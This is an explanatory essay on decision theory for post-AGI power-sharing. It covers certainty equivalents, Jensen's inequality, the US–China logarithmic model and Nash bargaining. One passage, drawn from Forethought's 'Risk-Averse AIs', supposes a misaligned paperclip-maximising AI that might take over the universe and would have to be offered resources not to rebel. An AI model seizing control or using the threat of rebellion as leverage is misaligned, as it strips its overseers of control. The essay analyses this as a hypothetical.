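# When negotiated shares beat a winner-take-all gamble for control of the future

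## The choice between an agreed share and a gamble for everything

Groups that want different things from the same resources can compete for all of them or agree beforehand to divide them. Political scientists and economists have long studied this choice in disputes over territory and money. More recently, writers on the long-term future have applied it to everything that people and their machines might one day control, including the matter and energy of other stars. They focus on the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The winner might gain such a lead that no rival could ever resist, and would then decide the future alone.

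A common claim is that every side should prefer a guaranteed share to a contest for everything, as long as nobody knows who would win. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the US and China could bind themselves in advance to share the benefits, because each values a guaranteed 20% of power and resources above a 20% chance of all of it. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could reshape society, and an intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up its own development.) This preference seems right for most people thinking about their own wealth, but it is much less obvious for someone whose aims have no natural stopping point and who could use the last galaxy as well as the first.

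### The terms and the test

Suppose two groups, A and B, have different aims for 100 units of future resources. A wants as many flourishing minds as possible, and B wants untouched wilderness. Each group has a value system, which is a set of aims that ranks possible futures. A future in which A holds all 100 units ranks highest for A and lowest for B. The groups could agree on a settlement, which gives each a fixed share, say 50 units. Or they could take the gamble, a contest without an agreement in which one side ends up with everything. In this example, each group has a 50% chance of getting all 100 units and a 50% chance of getting none.

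To choose between 50 units for certain and a coin flip for 100 or nothing, A needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, not just which is better. A utility function represents this by giving each outcome a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose A's utility is the square root of A's resources. Then 100 units have a utility of 10 and 50 units a utility of about 7.1, so losing half the resources reduces A's utility by less than a third. The coin flip has an expected utility of only 5, so A should take the certain 50.

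A makes this comparison ex ante, while the outcome is still uncertain. Ex post, once the contest is over, a winner could see that settling would have left it with 50 fewer units. That doesn't make settling a mistake, just as it isn't a mistake to insure a house that never burns down. Fin Moorhouse's essay *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Forethought, 2026) also uses the insurance comparison, to make a point about timing. Nobody can insure a house after lightning has struck it, and a side that already knows it will win no longer has this reason to share.

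A side's certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount of resources that it finds exactly as good as the gamble. For A it is 25 units, because the square root of 25 is 5, the gamble's expected utility. A would accept 26 units rather than compete, and would refuse 24. If B has the same utility function, its certainty equivalent is also 25. Together the two sides need just over 50 of the 100 units to prefer a deal. The surplus is the 50 units left after each side receives its certainty equivalent.

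The general rule, which Forethought's 2026 essay sets out in an appendix, follows directly. A division that both sides prefer to the gamble exists exactly when

certainty equivalent of A + certainty equivalent of B < total to be divided.

If the two sides' certainty equivalents add up to less than the whole, each side can take its own plus part of the surplus, and both will prefer this to the gamble. Conversely, if both sides prefer some division to the gamble, each must be getting more than its certainty equivalent, so the certainty equivalents must add up to less than the whole. Such a settlement has ex ante dominance over the gamble, meaning that every side prefers it beforehand, by its own values and beliefs.

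How the test comes out depends heavily on the shape of the utility functions. At even odds, with 100 units at stake and no damage from fighting, four simple pairs give these results:

| How the sides value resources | A's certainty equivalent | B's certainty equivalent | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both by the square root | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| A by the square root, B in proportion | 25 | 50 | 25 |
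| Both in proportion | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Both by the square | 70.7 | 70.7 | −41.4 |

A side is linear in resources if twice as much is worth twice as much to it, at any scale. When both sides are linear, the surplus is exactly zero, and an even split is neither better nor worse than the coin flip. When only one side is linear, a surplus remains, because the test depends on the sum and a side willing to accept a smaller share can make up for the other. When value grows faster than resources, as in the last row, no division of the 100 units will satisfy both sides.

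The test shows only that at least one division is acceptable to all sides. In the earlier example of two groups with square-root utility, if A's chance of winning is 80%, its certainty equivalent rises to 64 units and B's falls to 4, which still leaves a surplus of 32. Both prefer an 80–20 split to the contest. But A would reject an equal split, because 50 units are worth less to it than an 80% chance of getting everything. The claim that all sides should prefer an agreed share therefore holds only if the share at least roughly reflects what each could expect from competing.

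The test can account for how much A detests what B would do with its portion. When the total is fixed, A's share determines B's, so A's utility function can count both the good A does with its own share and the harm, in A's view, that B does with the rest.

### From the causes of war to the division of the future

The argument began as a puzzle about why rational states go to war. Fighting destroys things whoever wins, so two states that could foresee the result would both do better to adopt it without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon showed that, under broad assumptions, there is always a range of offers that both sides prefer to war. Many scholars had thought that some wars happen simply because each side expects to gain more than it loses. Fearon objected that this may explain why a state would rather fight than leave things as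 they are, but not why it would rather fight than accept a better offer.

An explanation of war therefore has to identify why the two sides did not reach such a bargain. Fearon found two convincing reasons. States have private information about their strength and resolve, with strong incentives to misrepresent it, and they may be unable to commit to the terms. He also granted that some prizes might be impossible to divide, but he thought this was rarely the real obstacle.

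Brian Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) cites Fearon and extends the argument from states to value systems. Tomasik imagines two movements racing to control the first AGI, each with a 50% chance of winning. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems with all the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to end that suffering even if most wild habitats disappear. If victory is worth 100 to either movement and defeat 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for each. But the welfarists could concentrate on the animals the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger species do not depend on, and Tomasik suggests that this kind of compromise might be worth 60 to each. The calculation leaves out any damage from fighting, so the whole gain comes from how compatible the two sets of aims are.

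The idea that such deals should be made early was circulating at about the same time. *Superintelligence 28*, an online summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists the advantage of starting to collaborate before anyone knows who will benefit more, and the drawback that the project does not yet look important to the people who would have to collaborate.

*Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, considers whether the world could reach a near-best outcome even if only a minority ever came to hold the correct moral view. They see trade between people with different moral views as the main source of hope. If most people wanted a pleasant, recognisably human utopia and a smaller group wanted the greatest possible total of wellbeing, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both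 would get nearly all they wanted. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think mutual gains are especially unlikely when the prevailing views are linear in resources and give the distant future full weight, because each such view would probably favour its own very specific use of every galaxy.

Moorhouse's 2026 essay uses certainty equivalents to model a deal between the US and China, made before either knows which of them would dominate. Fighting destroys almost nothing in that model, and the surplus arises because both powers dislike the risk of ending up with next to nothing. Fearon's argument holds even for states that are indifferent to risk, provided war causes losses, although he noted that risk aversion would be enough without them. One argument may therefore apply to a value system when the other doesn't. For example, a group whose values are linear in resources has no reason to accept a smaller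 expected share in return for certainty, but it has a strong reason to avoid destroying galaxies it wants to use.

### Better for both sides, and perhaps still not good

Ex ante dominance depends on the values of the sides that sign a settlement, whether or not those values are good. Forethought's 2025 essay therefore distinguishes the parties' gains from the value of the resulting world on the correct moral view. Suppose that, on the correct view, value is linear in resources and the rival's projects are worth nothing, and that the group holding this view has a 20% chance of winning. A settlement that gives the group 25 of 100 units is better than the expected 20 from gambling, but on the correct view three quarters of the future is still wasted.

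Tomasik concedes that such compromises are "necessarily weighted by power" and sees no way around it. The calculation leaves out those with no power, so a settlement under which two groups each keep digital minds in miserable servitude would pass the certainty-equivalent test if both groups preferred it. The 2026 essay's general case for such deals is that every party improves its prospects and nobody else suffers, but the test covers only the first part.

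The test also does not guard against poor judgement. Forethought gives the example of the vouchers that the Russian government distributed to all citizens in the 1990s, each one a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, and they sold almost at once for trivial sums. Each seller presumably preferred the cash at the time. A group that signs away most of the cosmos before thinking about what it could do there might be making the same mistake.

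Moorhouse does offer a moral argument for early power-sharing, but it draws on other premises. He argues that a future with several centres of power would be more diverse, which should appeal to anyone unsure which values are right. He also compares early deals with the "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules for a society without knowing what place they will occupy in it. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that, under certain assumptions, people in that position would choose the arrangement with the greatest weighted sum of everyone's utilities. Moorhouse calls the veil partial for two powers racing for AGI, because each knows who it is, what it wants and roughly how strong it is.

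### What the claim depends on

A surplus has three main sources, any one of which can produce it alone. With diminishing returns, each extra unit of resources adds less value than the one before, so a side will accept a smaller guaranteed amount in place of the gamble. Complementary demands let a settlement give each side what it values most, as when one group needs planets for their iron and the other needs stars for their energy. Deadweight costs, the value that conflict destroys or uses up, shrink the winner's prize, which makes competing less attractive to everyone.

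Correct beliefs about the odds keep the two sides from together demanding more than there is. If A and B are both certain of victory, each will hold out for the full 100 units, however large the surplus would look to a better-informed observer.

Popular versions of the claim usually take two further conditions for granted. The first is that the sides can divide the prize or find a substitute for dividing it, as they would have to if two princes claimed the same throne. The second is that they expect the agreement to last. Forethought points out that a party which grows confident of taking nearly everything has a strong motive to break its word, and that the usual penalties of sanctions and a damaged reputation mean little to a power that nobody can resist any longer. Even a fairly small risk of betrayal can make the agreement worse than the gamble. In the square-root example at even odds,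 a 30% risk that B will later seize everything cuts the value of A's 50 units from 7.07 to 4.95, slightly less than the value of the gamble.

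## How diminishing returns favour a guaranteed share

If both sides agree on the odds of winning and would keep a deal, diminishing returns are enough to make a share better than a contest, even if fighting would destroy nothing.

The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli explained the basic idea in 1738 in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*. He imagined a very poor man holding a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket pays 10,000 on average, yet Bernoulli thought the man could sensibly sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish to refuse to buy it at that price. The same ticket is worth more to the rich man because a thousand ducats makes far more difference to someone poor, so the poor man has more reason to avoid the risk.

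Bernoulli proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth its owner already has. Going from 10 ducats to 20 then adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician from Geneva, had suggested the square root ten years earlier, so that 40 million ducats would give twice the satisfaction of 10 million. Both curves are concave, meaning that they keep rising but get flatter.

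### Jensen's inequality

For any concave utility function, a guaranteed amount is better than a gamble with the same average. This is Jensen's inequality, which in symbols is

u(average of R) > average of u(R),

where R is an uncertain amount of resources and u is the utility function.

On a graph of the square-root curve from 0 to 100 units, a straight line joins the curve's two ends. The height of the line at its midpoint is the expected utility of a coin flip between 0 and 100. The curve is higher than the line at 50 units because the first 50 units add more utility than the last 50. The curve matches the line's midpoint height at 25 units, the certainty equivalent from the earlier example. Two sides with this curve and even odds will therefore both accept any split from 25–75 to 75–25, although at either extreme one of them is indifferent.

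Jensen's inequality also implies that if returns diminish for both sides, both prefer dividing the prize in proportion to their chances of winning over gambling for all of it. Suppose A has an 80% chance of winning 100 units, B has a 20% chance, and the loser gets nothing. On average, A would get 80 units and B would get 20. Each side prefers a guarantee of its average to the gamble, and the two averages add up to exactly 100, so both guarantees can be met. The two sides can use this split without knowing each other's utility functions, or even their own.

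Bernoulli used the same reasoning to warn against gambling. If two players with 100 ducats each stake 50 on a fair coin flip, each will end up with 50 or 150. By his logarithmic rule, this prospect is worth the square root of 50 × 150, or just under 87 ducats. Each player loses more than 13 ducats of value by agreeing to play, and Bernoulli called this "Nature's admonition to avoid the dice altogether". Rivals for control of the future may be unable to avoid the gamble, since each must take it if the other refuses to settle. But they can use the same calculation to work out what a settlement is worth. Two people already committed to Bernoulli's game, for example, would each pay up to 13 ducats to cancel it.

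The case for sharing grows stronger as the number of rivals increases. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) suggest that most people would much rather have certain power over one life, their own, than a 10% chance of power over ten lives. With square-root utility, that 10% chance is worth only as much as certain power over a tenth of a life. If ten groups with this utility function compete on equal terms for 100 units, each group's chance of winning is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 1 unit. Together the ten chances are worth 10 units, so sharing the full 100 leaves a surplus of 90. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligent AI, so Bostrom and colleagues favour something like an insurance scheme that would redistribute part of the gains, whoever makes them.

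### The US–China model

Moorhouse's 2026 essay for Forethought gives a numerical example of a deal between two great powers. The US and China each control 10 units of resources today. If they race, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival can resist it. The winner will then control 10,000 units and the loser will control 1. Each power's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so each tenfold increase adds one point. That makes 10,000 units worth 4 points and 1 unit worth 0.

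If p is the probability that the US wins, the race has an expected utility of 4p for the US and 4(1 − p) for China. Converting these utilities back into resources gives

certainty equivalent of the US = 10^(4p)

certainty equivalent of China = 10^(4(1 − p))

surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)).

At even odds each certainty equivalent is 10², or 100 units. The two powers need just over 200 of the 10,000 units to prefer a deal, which leaves a surplus of 9,800. Any split that gives each side more than 1% is better for both than racing. As one side pulls ahead, the surplus falls:

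| Chance that the US wins | US certainty equivalent | China's certainty equivalent | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

In this model the US should accept 40% of the future even when it has a 90% chance of getting all of it, because utility is logarithmic. Going from 10,000 units to 5,000 lowers US utility by only 0.3 points, while going from 5,000 to 1 lowers it by 3.7. A certain loss of half the prize is therefore about as bad as an 8% chance of losing the race. If p is the US chance of winning, the US prefers a guaranteed 5,000 units as long as 4p is less than the logarithm of 5,000, which is about 3.70, so p must be below about 92%. The same holds for China, so both prefer an even split when the US chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. With square-root utility and nothing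 left for the loser, the range would be only 29% to 71%.

Moorhouse also states that some deal is better for both sides at any odds short of certainty. This is true unless the favourite's chance of winning is within about 0.00001 of certainty. The exception arises because the race leaves 10,001 units in total, 10,000 with the winner and 1 with the loser, but the agreement divides only 10,000. If the agreement could divide all 10,001 units, the exception would disappear.

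### What the loser keeps

The results depend heavily on the assumption that the loser keeps one unit. With logarithmic utility, the certainty equivalent at even odds is the geometric mean of the two outcomes (the square root of their product), which is very sensitive to the smaller one. If the outcomes are 10,000 and 1, raising the 1 to 100 increases the geometric mean from 100 to 1,000, while the ordinary average hardly changes.

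| Units the loser keeps | Each side's certainty equivalent at even odds | Surplus from dividing 10,000 units | Highest odds at which the favourite accepts half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9,800 | 92% |
| 10 | 316 | 9,368 | 90% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 3,162 | 3,675 | 70% |

If losing the race left a power with the 10 units it has today, the case for a deal would be almost as strong as before. The case would be weaker if the loser ended up with 1,000 units, a hundred times what it has today, because each side would then want nearly a third of the prize before agreeing. The missing-unit problem would also become significant. The race would leave 11,000 units in total, so if the agreement still divided only 10,000, no deal would be possible once the favourite's chance passed about 95%. An agreement covering all 11,000 would have a surplus of 4,675 at even odds, and some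 acceptable split would exist at any odds short of certainty.

At the other extreme, a loser that keeps nothing has a utility of minus infinity. A power with a 99.99% chance of winning would then prefer any guaranteed share, however small, to the race. It's hard to believe any government thinks like this, so the model probably exaggerates the surplus when the fallback is close to zero. Square-root utility is much less sensitive to the fallback. For the same race, increasing the loser's fallback from 1 unit to 1,000 raises each side's certainty equivalent at even odds from about 2,550 to 4,331.

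Bernoulli recognised that whether a gamble is worth taking depends on what else a person owns. In his example, a merchant in St Petersburg is waiting for a cargo worth 10,000 rubles, and 5 in every 100 ships on the route sink. An insurer charges 800 rubles to cover the cargo, while the average loss is 500. Bernoulli calculated that the merchant should buy the insurance only if his other wealth is below 5,043 rubles. In a contest for control of the future, what a power would still have after losing corresponds to the merchant's other wealth.

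How much a loser would keep depends partly on the winner's generosity, and even slight generosity might leave the loser well off. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so rich that 0.1% of its income could give everyone in the world an excellent quality of life. In Moorhouse's units, 0.1% of the winner's 10,000 is 10, which is what each power holds today. So a side that trusts its rival to be slightly generous has less to fear from losing, and therefore less reason to settle. In the logarithmic model, though, this trust raises its certainty equivalent only from 1% of the prize to about 3%.

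Sharing can also benefit both sides when the loser would keep something. Moorhouse gives another example in which two agents with square-root utility face a gamble with equal odds. One will end up with 100 units and the other with 25. If they agree to pool everything, each is guaranteed 62.5 units, whereas the gamble is worth only 56.25 to each. The surplus from pooling is a tenth of the total, compared with half when the loser gets nothing. The same reasoning applies to any risk-averse parties whose fortunes do not rise and fall exactly together.

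### Why the surplus shrinks as the odds become clearer

In these examples, the surplus is largest when neither side is ahead. The likely winner usually becomes clearer as a race goes on, and Moorhouse argues that both sides should therefore expect the surplus to shrink, whatever the odds are today.

His proof starts from the fact that a fair forecast does not drift. Suppose the US has an 80% chance of winning on today's evidence, but both sides expect next year's estimate to average 85%. Then they already have reason to raise today's estimate to 85%. If they reason correctly, today's figure must equal the average of the figures they might hold next year. (Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.)

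The surplus, however, is concave in the odds. It falls slowly at first as the odds move away from even, and then faster and faster. In the logarithmic model its second derivative with respect to p is

−16 (ln 10)² × [10^(4p) + 10^(4(1 − p))],

which is negative for every p. Jensen's inequality therefore applies again, this time to the surplus itself, and the average of next year's possible surpluses must be lower than today's surplus. For example, suppose that the US chance is 80% and that a year of news will move it to either 70% or 90%, with equal probability. The surplus, now 8,409, will rise to 9,353 or fall to 6,016. The average is 7,685, a drop of 724.

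In the square-root case, with 100 units at stake and nothing for the loser, the surplus is 200 × p(1 − p). Since p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no event, a standard measure of how uncertain it is, the surplus is 200 times the remaining uncertainty. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) shows that anyone who updates beliefs by the rules of probability must on average become more certain as new information comes in. Some surprises will make the race look closer, but the two sides can't expect that on average.

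Information can destroy opportunities to share risk. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, considered people who own claims to corn that pay out only in particular weather. If someone announces the weather before trading starts, claims on the wrong weather become worthless, and their owners can no longer protect themselves by trading. Hirshleifer concluded that risk-averse people would pay a well-informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded, after which the announcement would do them no harm. By the same reasoning, two rival powers would do better to sign an agreement before they find out who is ahead.

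Hirshleifer noted, however, that when people also produce things, early information helps them invest in the right ones, and this gain may outweigh the extra risk. *The Two Faces of Information*, a 2021 working paper, models both effects together and sets out when free and accurate public information leaves society worse off. News about which AI systems are safe clearly has productive uses that both sides share, while news about who is winning a race for AGI probably has few. The two kinds of news may well arrive together.

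### Who gains from signing early

Moorhouse finds that the weaker side does better, on average, by making a deal early, even though its luck might change if it waited. Suppose whenever the two powers make a deal, each gets its certainty equivalent plus half the surplus. If they sign today, with the US chance at 80%, the US gets 5,789 units and China 4,211. If they wait for the year of news described above, the US will get either 5,308 or 6,989 units, and China either 4,692 or 3,011. Waiting therefore moves about 360 units, on average, from China to the US.

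This is because China's certainty equivalent is tiny in all these cases, between 2.5 and 16 units, so nearly everything it receives is its half of the surplus, and the surplus is shrinking. Good news for the US raises its certainty equivalent from 1,585 units to 3,981, while bad news lowers it only to 631. The stronger side can gain more from news than it can lose, so it has a reason to hold out.

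But China can offer the US enough today to make settling better than waiting. Next year's terms are uncertain and both powers dislike uncertainty, so each would accept somewhat less than its average share to settle now. In this example, 6,091 units today are as good to the US as next year's deal, and 3,759 are as good to China. These add up to 9,850, which leaves about 150 units to share. Any agreement that gives the US between 6,091 and 6,241 units today is better for both than waiting. Moorhouse appeals here to the Coase theorem, the economic result that parties who can bargain freely will reach an agreement that leaves no joint gain unused.

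These figures suggest that the two powers lose less by waiting than the shrinking surplus implies. The surplus falls by 724 units on average, but the powers gain only about 150 by signing a year earlier, because the 10,000 units will still be there to divide next year. An earlier deal only removes the risk of getting worse terms.

The loss from waiting grows quickly when the news is likely to be decisive. If the odds are even today but one side will be 99% sure of winning next year, that side will then receive about 9,560 units and the other about 440. Neither knows today which side it will be, so each values waiting at only 2,052 units, compared with 5,000 from an even split now. If the race might end before anyone signs, each must also account for the chance of getting no deal. The urgency in Moorhouse's argument comes mainly from cases like these, and much less from the steady decline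 of the surplus.

### Deciding before anyone is ready

People who wait also learn things unrelated to who will win. They may discover new uses for distant galaxies or change their minds about what is worth having. Moorhouse regards this as the main objection to early deals. He worries that people will later see that they reasoned poorly even given what they could have known at the time, which he distinguishes from ordinary hindsight. For the same reason, most societies stop children from taking on debt or signing long-term employment contracts. If AI has replaced most paid work, people who sign away too much may have no way to earn it back.

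Under the logarithmic model, a side with even odds of winning should accept as little as 101 of the 10,000 units. If it later concludes that it values resources linearly, it will have given up a gamble worth 5,000 units on average in return for 101. The faster a side believes its returns diminish, the worse the terms it will accept, and the more it can lose by misjudging its own values. It is uncertain whether anyone's returns diminish this fast at such a scale.

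Dividing resources in proportion to each side's odds of winning removes most of the danger of relying on the wrong utility function. A side with an even chance of winning that receives 5,000 of 10,000 units gains a great deal if its returns diminish and gives up almost nothing if they don't. Only a side for which value grows faster than resources would have good reason to regret the deal. Proportional division therefore seems a better guide for early deals than the full range of splits the model permits, most of which are acceptable only if the utility function is right.

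Moorhouse suggests several guardrails, mostly for private individuals. People might have to pass a test showing that they understand a deal before entering it, although he expects disagreement over how much understanding to require, as there is with euthanasia and some elective surgery. Deals could also include a clause that cancels them if an agreed future AI model finds that one party badly misjudged the terms. Courts already release people from contracts made under duress or by mistake, but not merely because someone judged poorly. A broader rule would need a judge who can tell a real mistake from regret over losing a fair bet, which may be difficult because every loser will have an incentive to claim a mistake.

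A cap on stakes is simpler and probably more robust. Moorhouse's example is a rule that nobody may commit more than 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. A similar rule for the US and China might require the winner to give the loser a tenth of the prize, leaving 9,000 units for the winner and 1,000 for the loser. At even odds, each power would value this deal as much as a guaranteed 3,000 units, compared with 100 for an unrestricted race and 5,000 for an even split. Measured in utility, the capped deal provides 87% of the even split's gain over the race, because the first units are worth so much more than the rest. This suggests that two powers with steeply diminishing returns could guarantee each other only a small share and still avoid the worst of the gamble.

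The two powers could also agree in stages. Moorhouse describes a first deal that covers only resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a promise to negotiate over the rest near the end of that period. He cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know what Antarctica's resources would be worth to them. However, a side that has become much stronger by the review will demand much better terms, so each side may race to become the stronger one. A staged deal therefore loses part of the benefit of agreeing early. In the example where one side becomes 99% sure of winning, each power would lose well over half of the value of an even split by postponing the division.

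Some readers of the essay have proposed committing to a procedure now and leaving the division for later. In a comment on Moorhouse's summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt asked why parties who would trust a future judge to cancel a bad deal shouldn't let wiser successors work out the whole exchange from a few general principles. Another commenter, OscarD, proposed that the US and China build a single superintelligent AI that gives each of them some influence over its decisions, because he thinks dividing the universe into two camps could lead to war and wasteful competition. The offer might also attract both powers if each expects a fair process of moral reflection to vindicate its own outlook. These proposals require less foresight than a fixed division but much more trust in the judge or the machine, and a power that doubts either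 may still prefer a fixed percentage.

A commenter on another copy of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* questions whether the parties need to sign anything in advance. Some agents might honour an insurance deal they would have wanted beforehand, so a winner would compensate the losers without having promised to. If both powers were like this and knew it, they could reflect for as long as they liked and share afterwards. The commenter admits there is no guarantee that everyone will be capable of this by the first time it matters. A power that is unsure of its rival therefore has a reason to get a promise in advance.

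## Linear values, indifference to risk, and why sharing and gambling can tie

The two powers in Moorhouse's model prefer a deal because their returns diminish. But for a group that wants as many flourishing minds as possible, the billionth galaxy may be worth as much as the first. Whether such a group should still accept a deal depends on its attitude to risk and on its rival.

### Two reasons to prefer a sure thing

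In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak compares two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin flip between $100 and nothing. One needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. The other would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but doesn't want to risk going home with nothing. Expected utility theory gives both people a utility function that flattens as money increases. Buchak thinks this misdescribes the second person, for whom money keeps its value and the caution is about the gamble as a whole.

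People can show the same caution in moral choices. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Hayden Wilkinson imagines a donor who can either pay for surgery that is certain to cure one person of blindness or fund lobbying that has a 1% chance of curing 101 people. Every cure is worth the same, so the lobbying is slightly better on average. A donor might still choose the surgery, and diminishing returns can't explain that choice.

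Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, starts from the worst outcome of a gamble and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability p:

value of the gamble = worst outcome + r(p) × (best outcome − worst outcome).

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility, and the side is risk-neutral about value, so it ranks gambles by their average alone. A cautious side gives the improvement less weight than its probability. One of Buchak's examples is r(p) = p², which makes an even chance of 100 units or nothing worth 0.25 × 100 = 25 units. This equals the average value of the worse of two independent tries, since both tries succeed only a quarter of the time.

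How value grows with resources and how a side treats uncertainty can therefore vary separately. For an even chance of 100 units or nothing, the certainty equivalents are:

| | Risk-neutral about value | Averse to risk, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Value linear in resources | 50 | 25 |
| Value grows as the square root | 25 | 6.25 |

Only a risk-neutral side with linear values insists on the gamble's average of 50 units. A side with both kinds of caution would accept 6.25 units, a sixteenth of the total, because it values the gamble at a quarter of the winner's utility of 10, and 6.25 units provide that utility of 2.5.

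The two remaining combinations, a linear side with Buchak's squared weighting and a risk-neutral side with square-root utility, have the same certainty equivalent at any odds. If a side's chance of winning is p, it values the contest at 100p² units in either case. Linear values alone therefore don't rule out a settlement, because two linear sides that are averse to risk in this way have a surplus of 50 units at even odds, just like the two square-root sides considered earlier.

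The two kinds of caution lead to different choices when the loser keeps something. The earlier coin flip between 100 units and 25 is worth 56.25 units to a side with square-root values, but only 43.75 to a cautious side with linear values. Having something to fall back on makes the gamble more attractive to a side whose first units matter most than to one that simply dislikes uncertainty.

It may be hard to tell which kind of caution people have. Buchak cites a result by the economist Matthew Rabin about someone who, at any level of wealth, turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. If diminishing returns were the only reason, this person would also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so ordinary reluctance to gamble is weak evidence that people's values have diminishing returns at the scale of galaxies.

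### Why two linear, risk-neutral sides have nothing to gain

Suppose A and B are both linear and risk-neutral. They agree that A's chance of winning is p, fighting would cost nothing, and their aims are wholly opposed, so that a unit used for one is lost to the other. The contest for 100 units is worth 100p to A and 100(1 − p) to B. These certainty equivalents add up to

100p + 100(1 − p) = 100,

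and the surplus is zero. If A has an 80% chance, it will refuse anything below 80 units and B will refuse anything below 20. The only split that neither refuses is 80–20, and both find it exactly as good as fighting.

No other agreement can make both sides better off on average than the gamble would. If a unit is worth 1 to whoever controls it, the two sides' values add up to 100 in every possible outcome, and therefore also on average, so one side can gain only what the other loses. This holds for a fixed share, an agreed lottery, a division in stages or any mixture of these. The same proof covers ten rivals, because their chances of winning also add up to 100%.

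The tie holds under some changes that one might expect to break it. Suppose A dislikes B's projects so much that each unit B controls lowers A's total value by a further h. If A controls s units, its total value is s − h(100 − s), which is still linear in s, so A's certainty equivalent is still 100p. The dislike widens the gap in value between winning and losing but favours neither option. The tie also holds if the loser keeps 10 units and the winner gets 90, although the amount the loser kept made a great difference in the logarithmic model.

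The parties also have no reason to hurry, because a deal creates no surplus that could shrink as the likely winner becomes clearer. If A's chance of winning is 80% today and is equally likely to be 70% or 90% next year, A can accept 80 units now or wait for a deal worth 70 or 90 units, which also averages 80.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) gives an example with a misaligned AI, one whose goals its developers did not intend. The AI wants as many paperclips as possible, can turn resources into paperclips at a constant rate, and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. To keep it from rebelling, people would have to offer it more than half of all resources. If humanity also had linear values, was risk-neutral, and agreed about the odds, it would refuse to give up that much, because its own 50% chance of keeping control would be worth as much to it as half of all resources.

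An exact tie is easily broken. Any loss from fighting, or any resource that both sides can use at once, makes sharing more attractive, while increasing returns or overconfidence make the contest more attractive.

### When only one side is linear

A linear, risk-neutral side can still benefit from a deal if its rival is more cautious. If A is linear, B has square-root utility and the odds are even, the surplus is 25 of the 100 units, and any deal that gives A between 50 and 75 units benefits both sides. In general, if A's chance of winning is p, the surplus is 100 × p(1 − p), half of what it would be if both sides had square-root utility.

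To predict where in this range the two sides will end up, economists often use the Nash bargaining solution. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, defines it as the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains in utility over having no deal. The mathematician John Nash derived it from a few conditions, including that no possible joint gain is wasted and that the result does not depend on the units used to measure each party's utility.

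If A receives s units, its gain over the contest is s − 50. B receives the other 100 − s units, and its gain is √(100 − s) − 5, because the contest has an expected utility of 5 for B. The solution therefore maximises

(s − 50) × (√(100 − s) − 5).

If we write y for √(100 − s) and set the derivative to zero, we get 3y² − 10y − 50 = 0, so y is about 6.08 and s is about 63. A gets 63% of the resources and B gets 37%, although their chances of winning are equal. To avoid the risk, B in effect accepts 13 units less than the gamble would give it on average.

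The faster B's returns diminish, the worse its terms become. In the US–China model, if one power had linear utility while the other kept its logarithmic utility, the Nash solution at even odds would give the linear power about 86% of the future. The other power would still gain by signing, because 14% is far better for it than a gamble with an even chance of leaving it a single unit.

### Why caution weakens a bargainer

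Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that a bargainer gets better terms against a more risk-averse opponent, under both the Nash solution and a well-known alternative. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, restate the theorems and attribute the effect to the fear that negotiations will break down.

Suppose a linear side and a square-root side are negotiating over 100 units, and both get nothing if the talks fail. They are considering an equal split, and each wonders whether to hold out for 55 units. The linear side would lose 50 units of value if the talks failed and gain 5 if it succeeded, so it can tolerate up to a 9% chance of breakdown. The square-root side can tolerate less than 5%, because the additional units matter less to it than the first 50. The linear side can therefore push harder. The Nash solution gives it two thirds of the resources, the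 point at which both sides would accept the same risk of breakdown for a slightly larger share.

Risk aversion weakens a negotiator mainly through fear of the worst outcomes. Rausser and Simon show that someone can be more averse than a rival to every risk except those that involve a breakdown or something about as bad, and still be the tougher negotiator. A group is therefore in a weak position if it is terrified of getting no galaxies, but not necessarily if it sees little difference between getting half of them and getting all of them.

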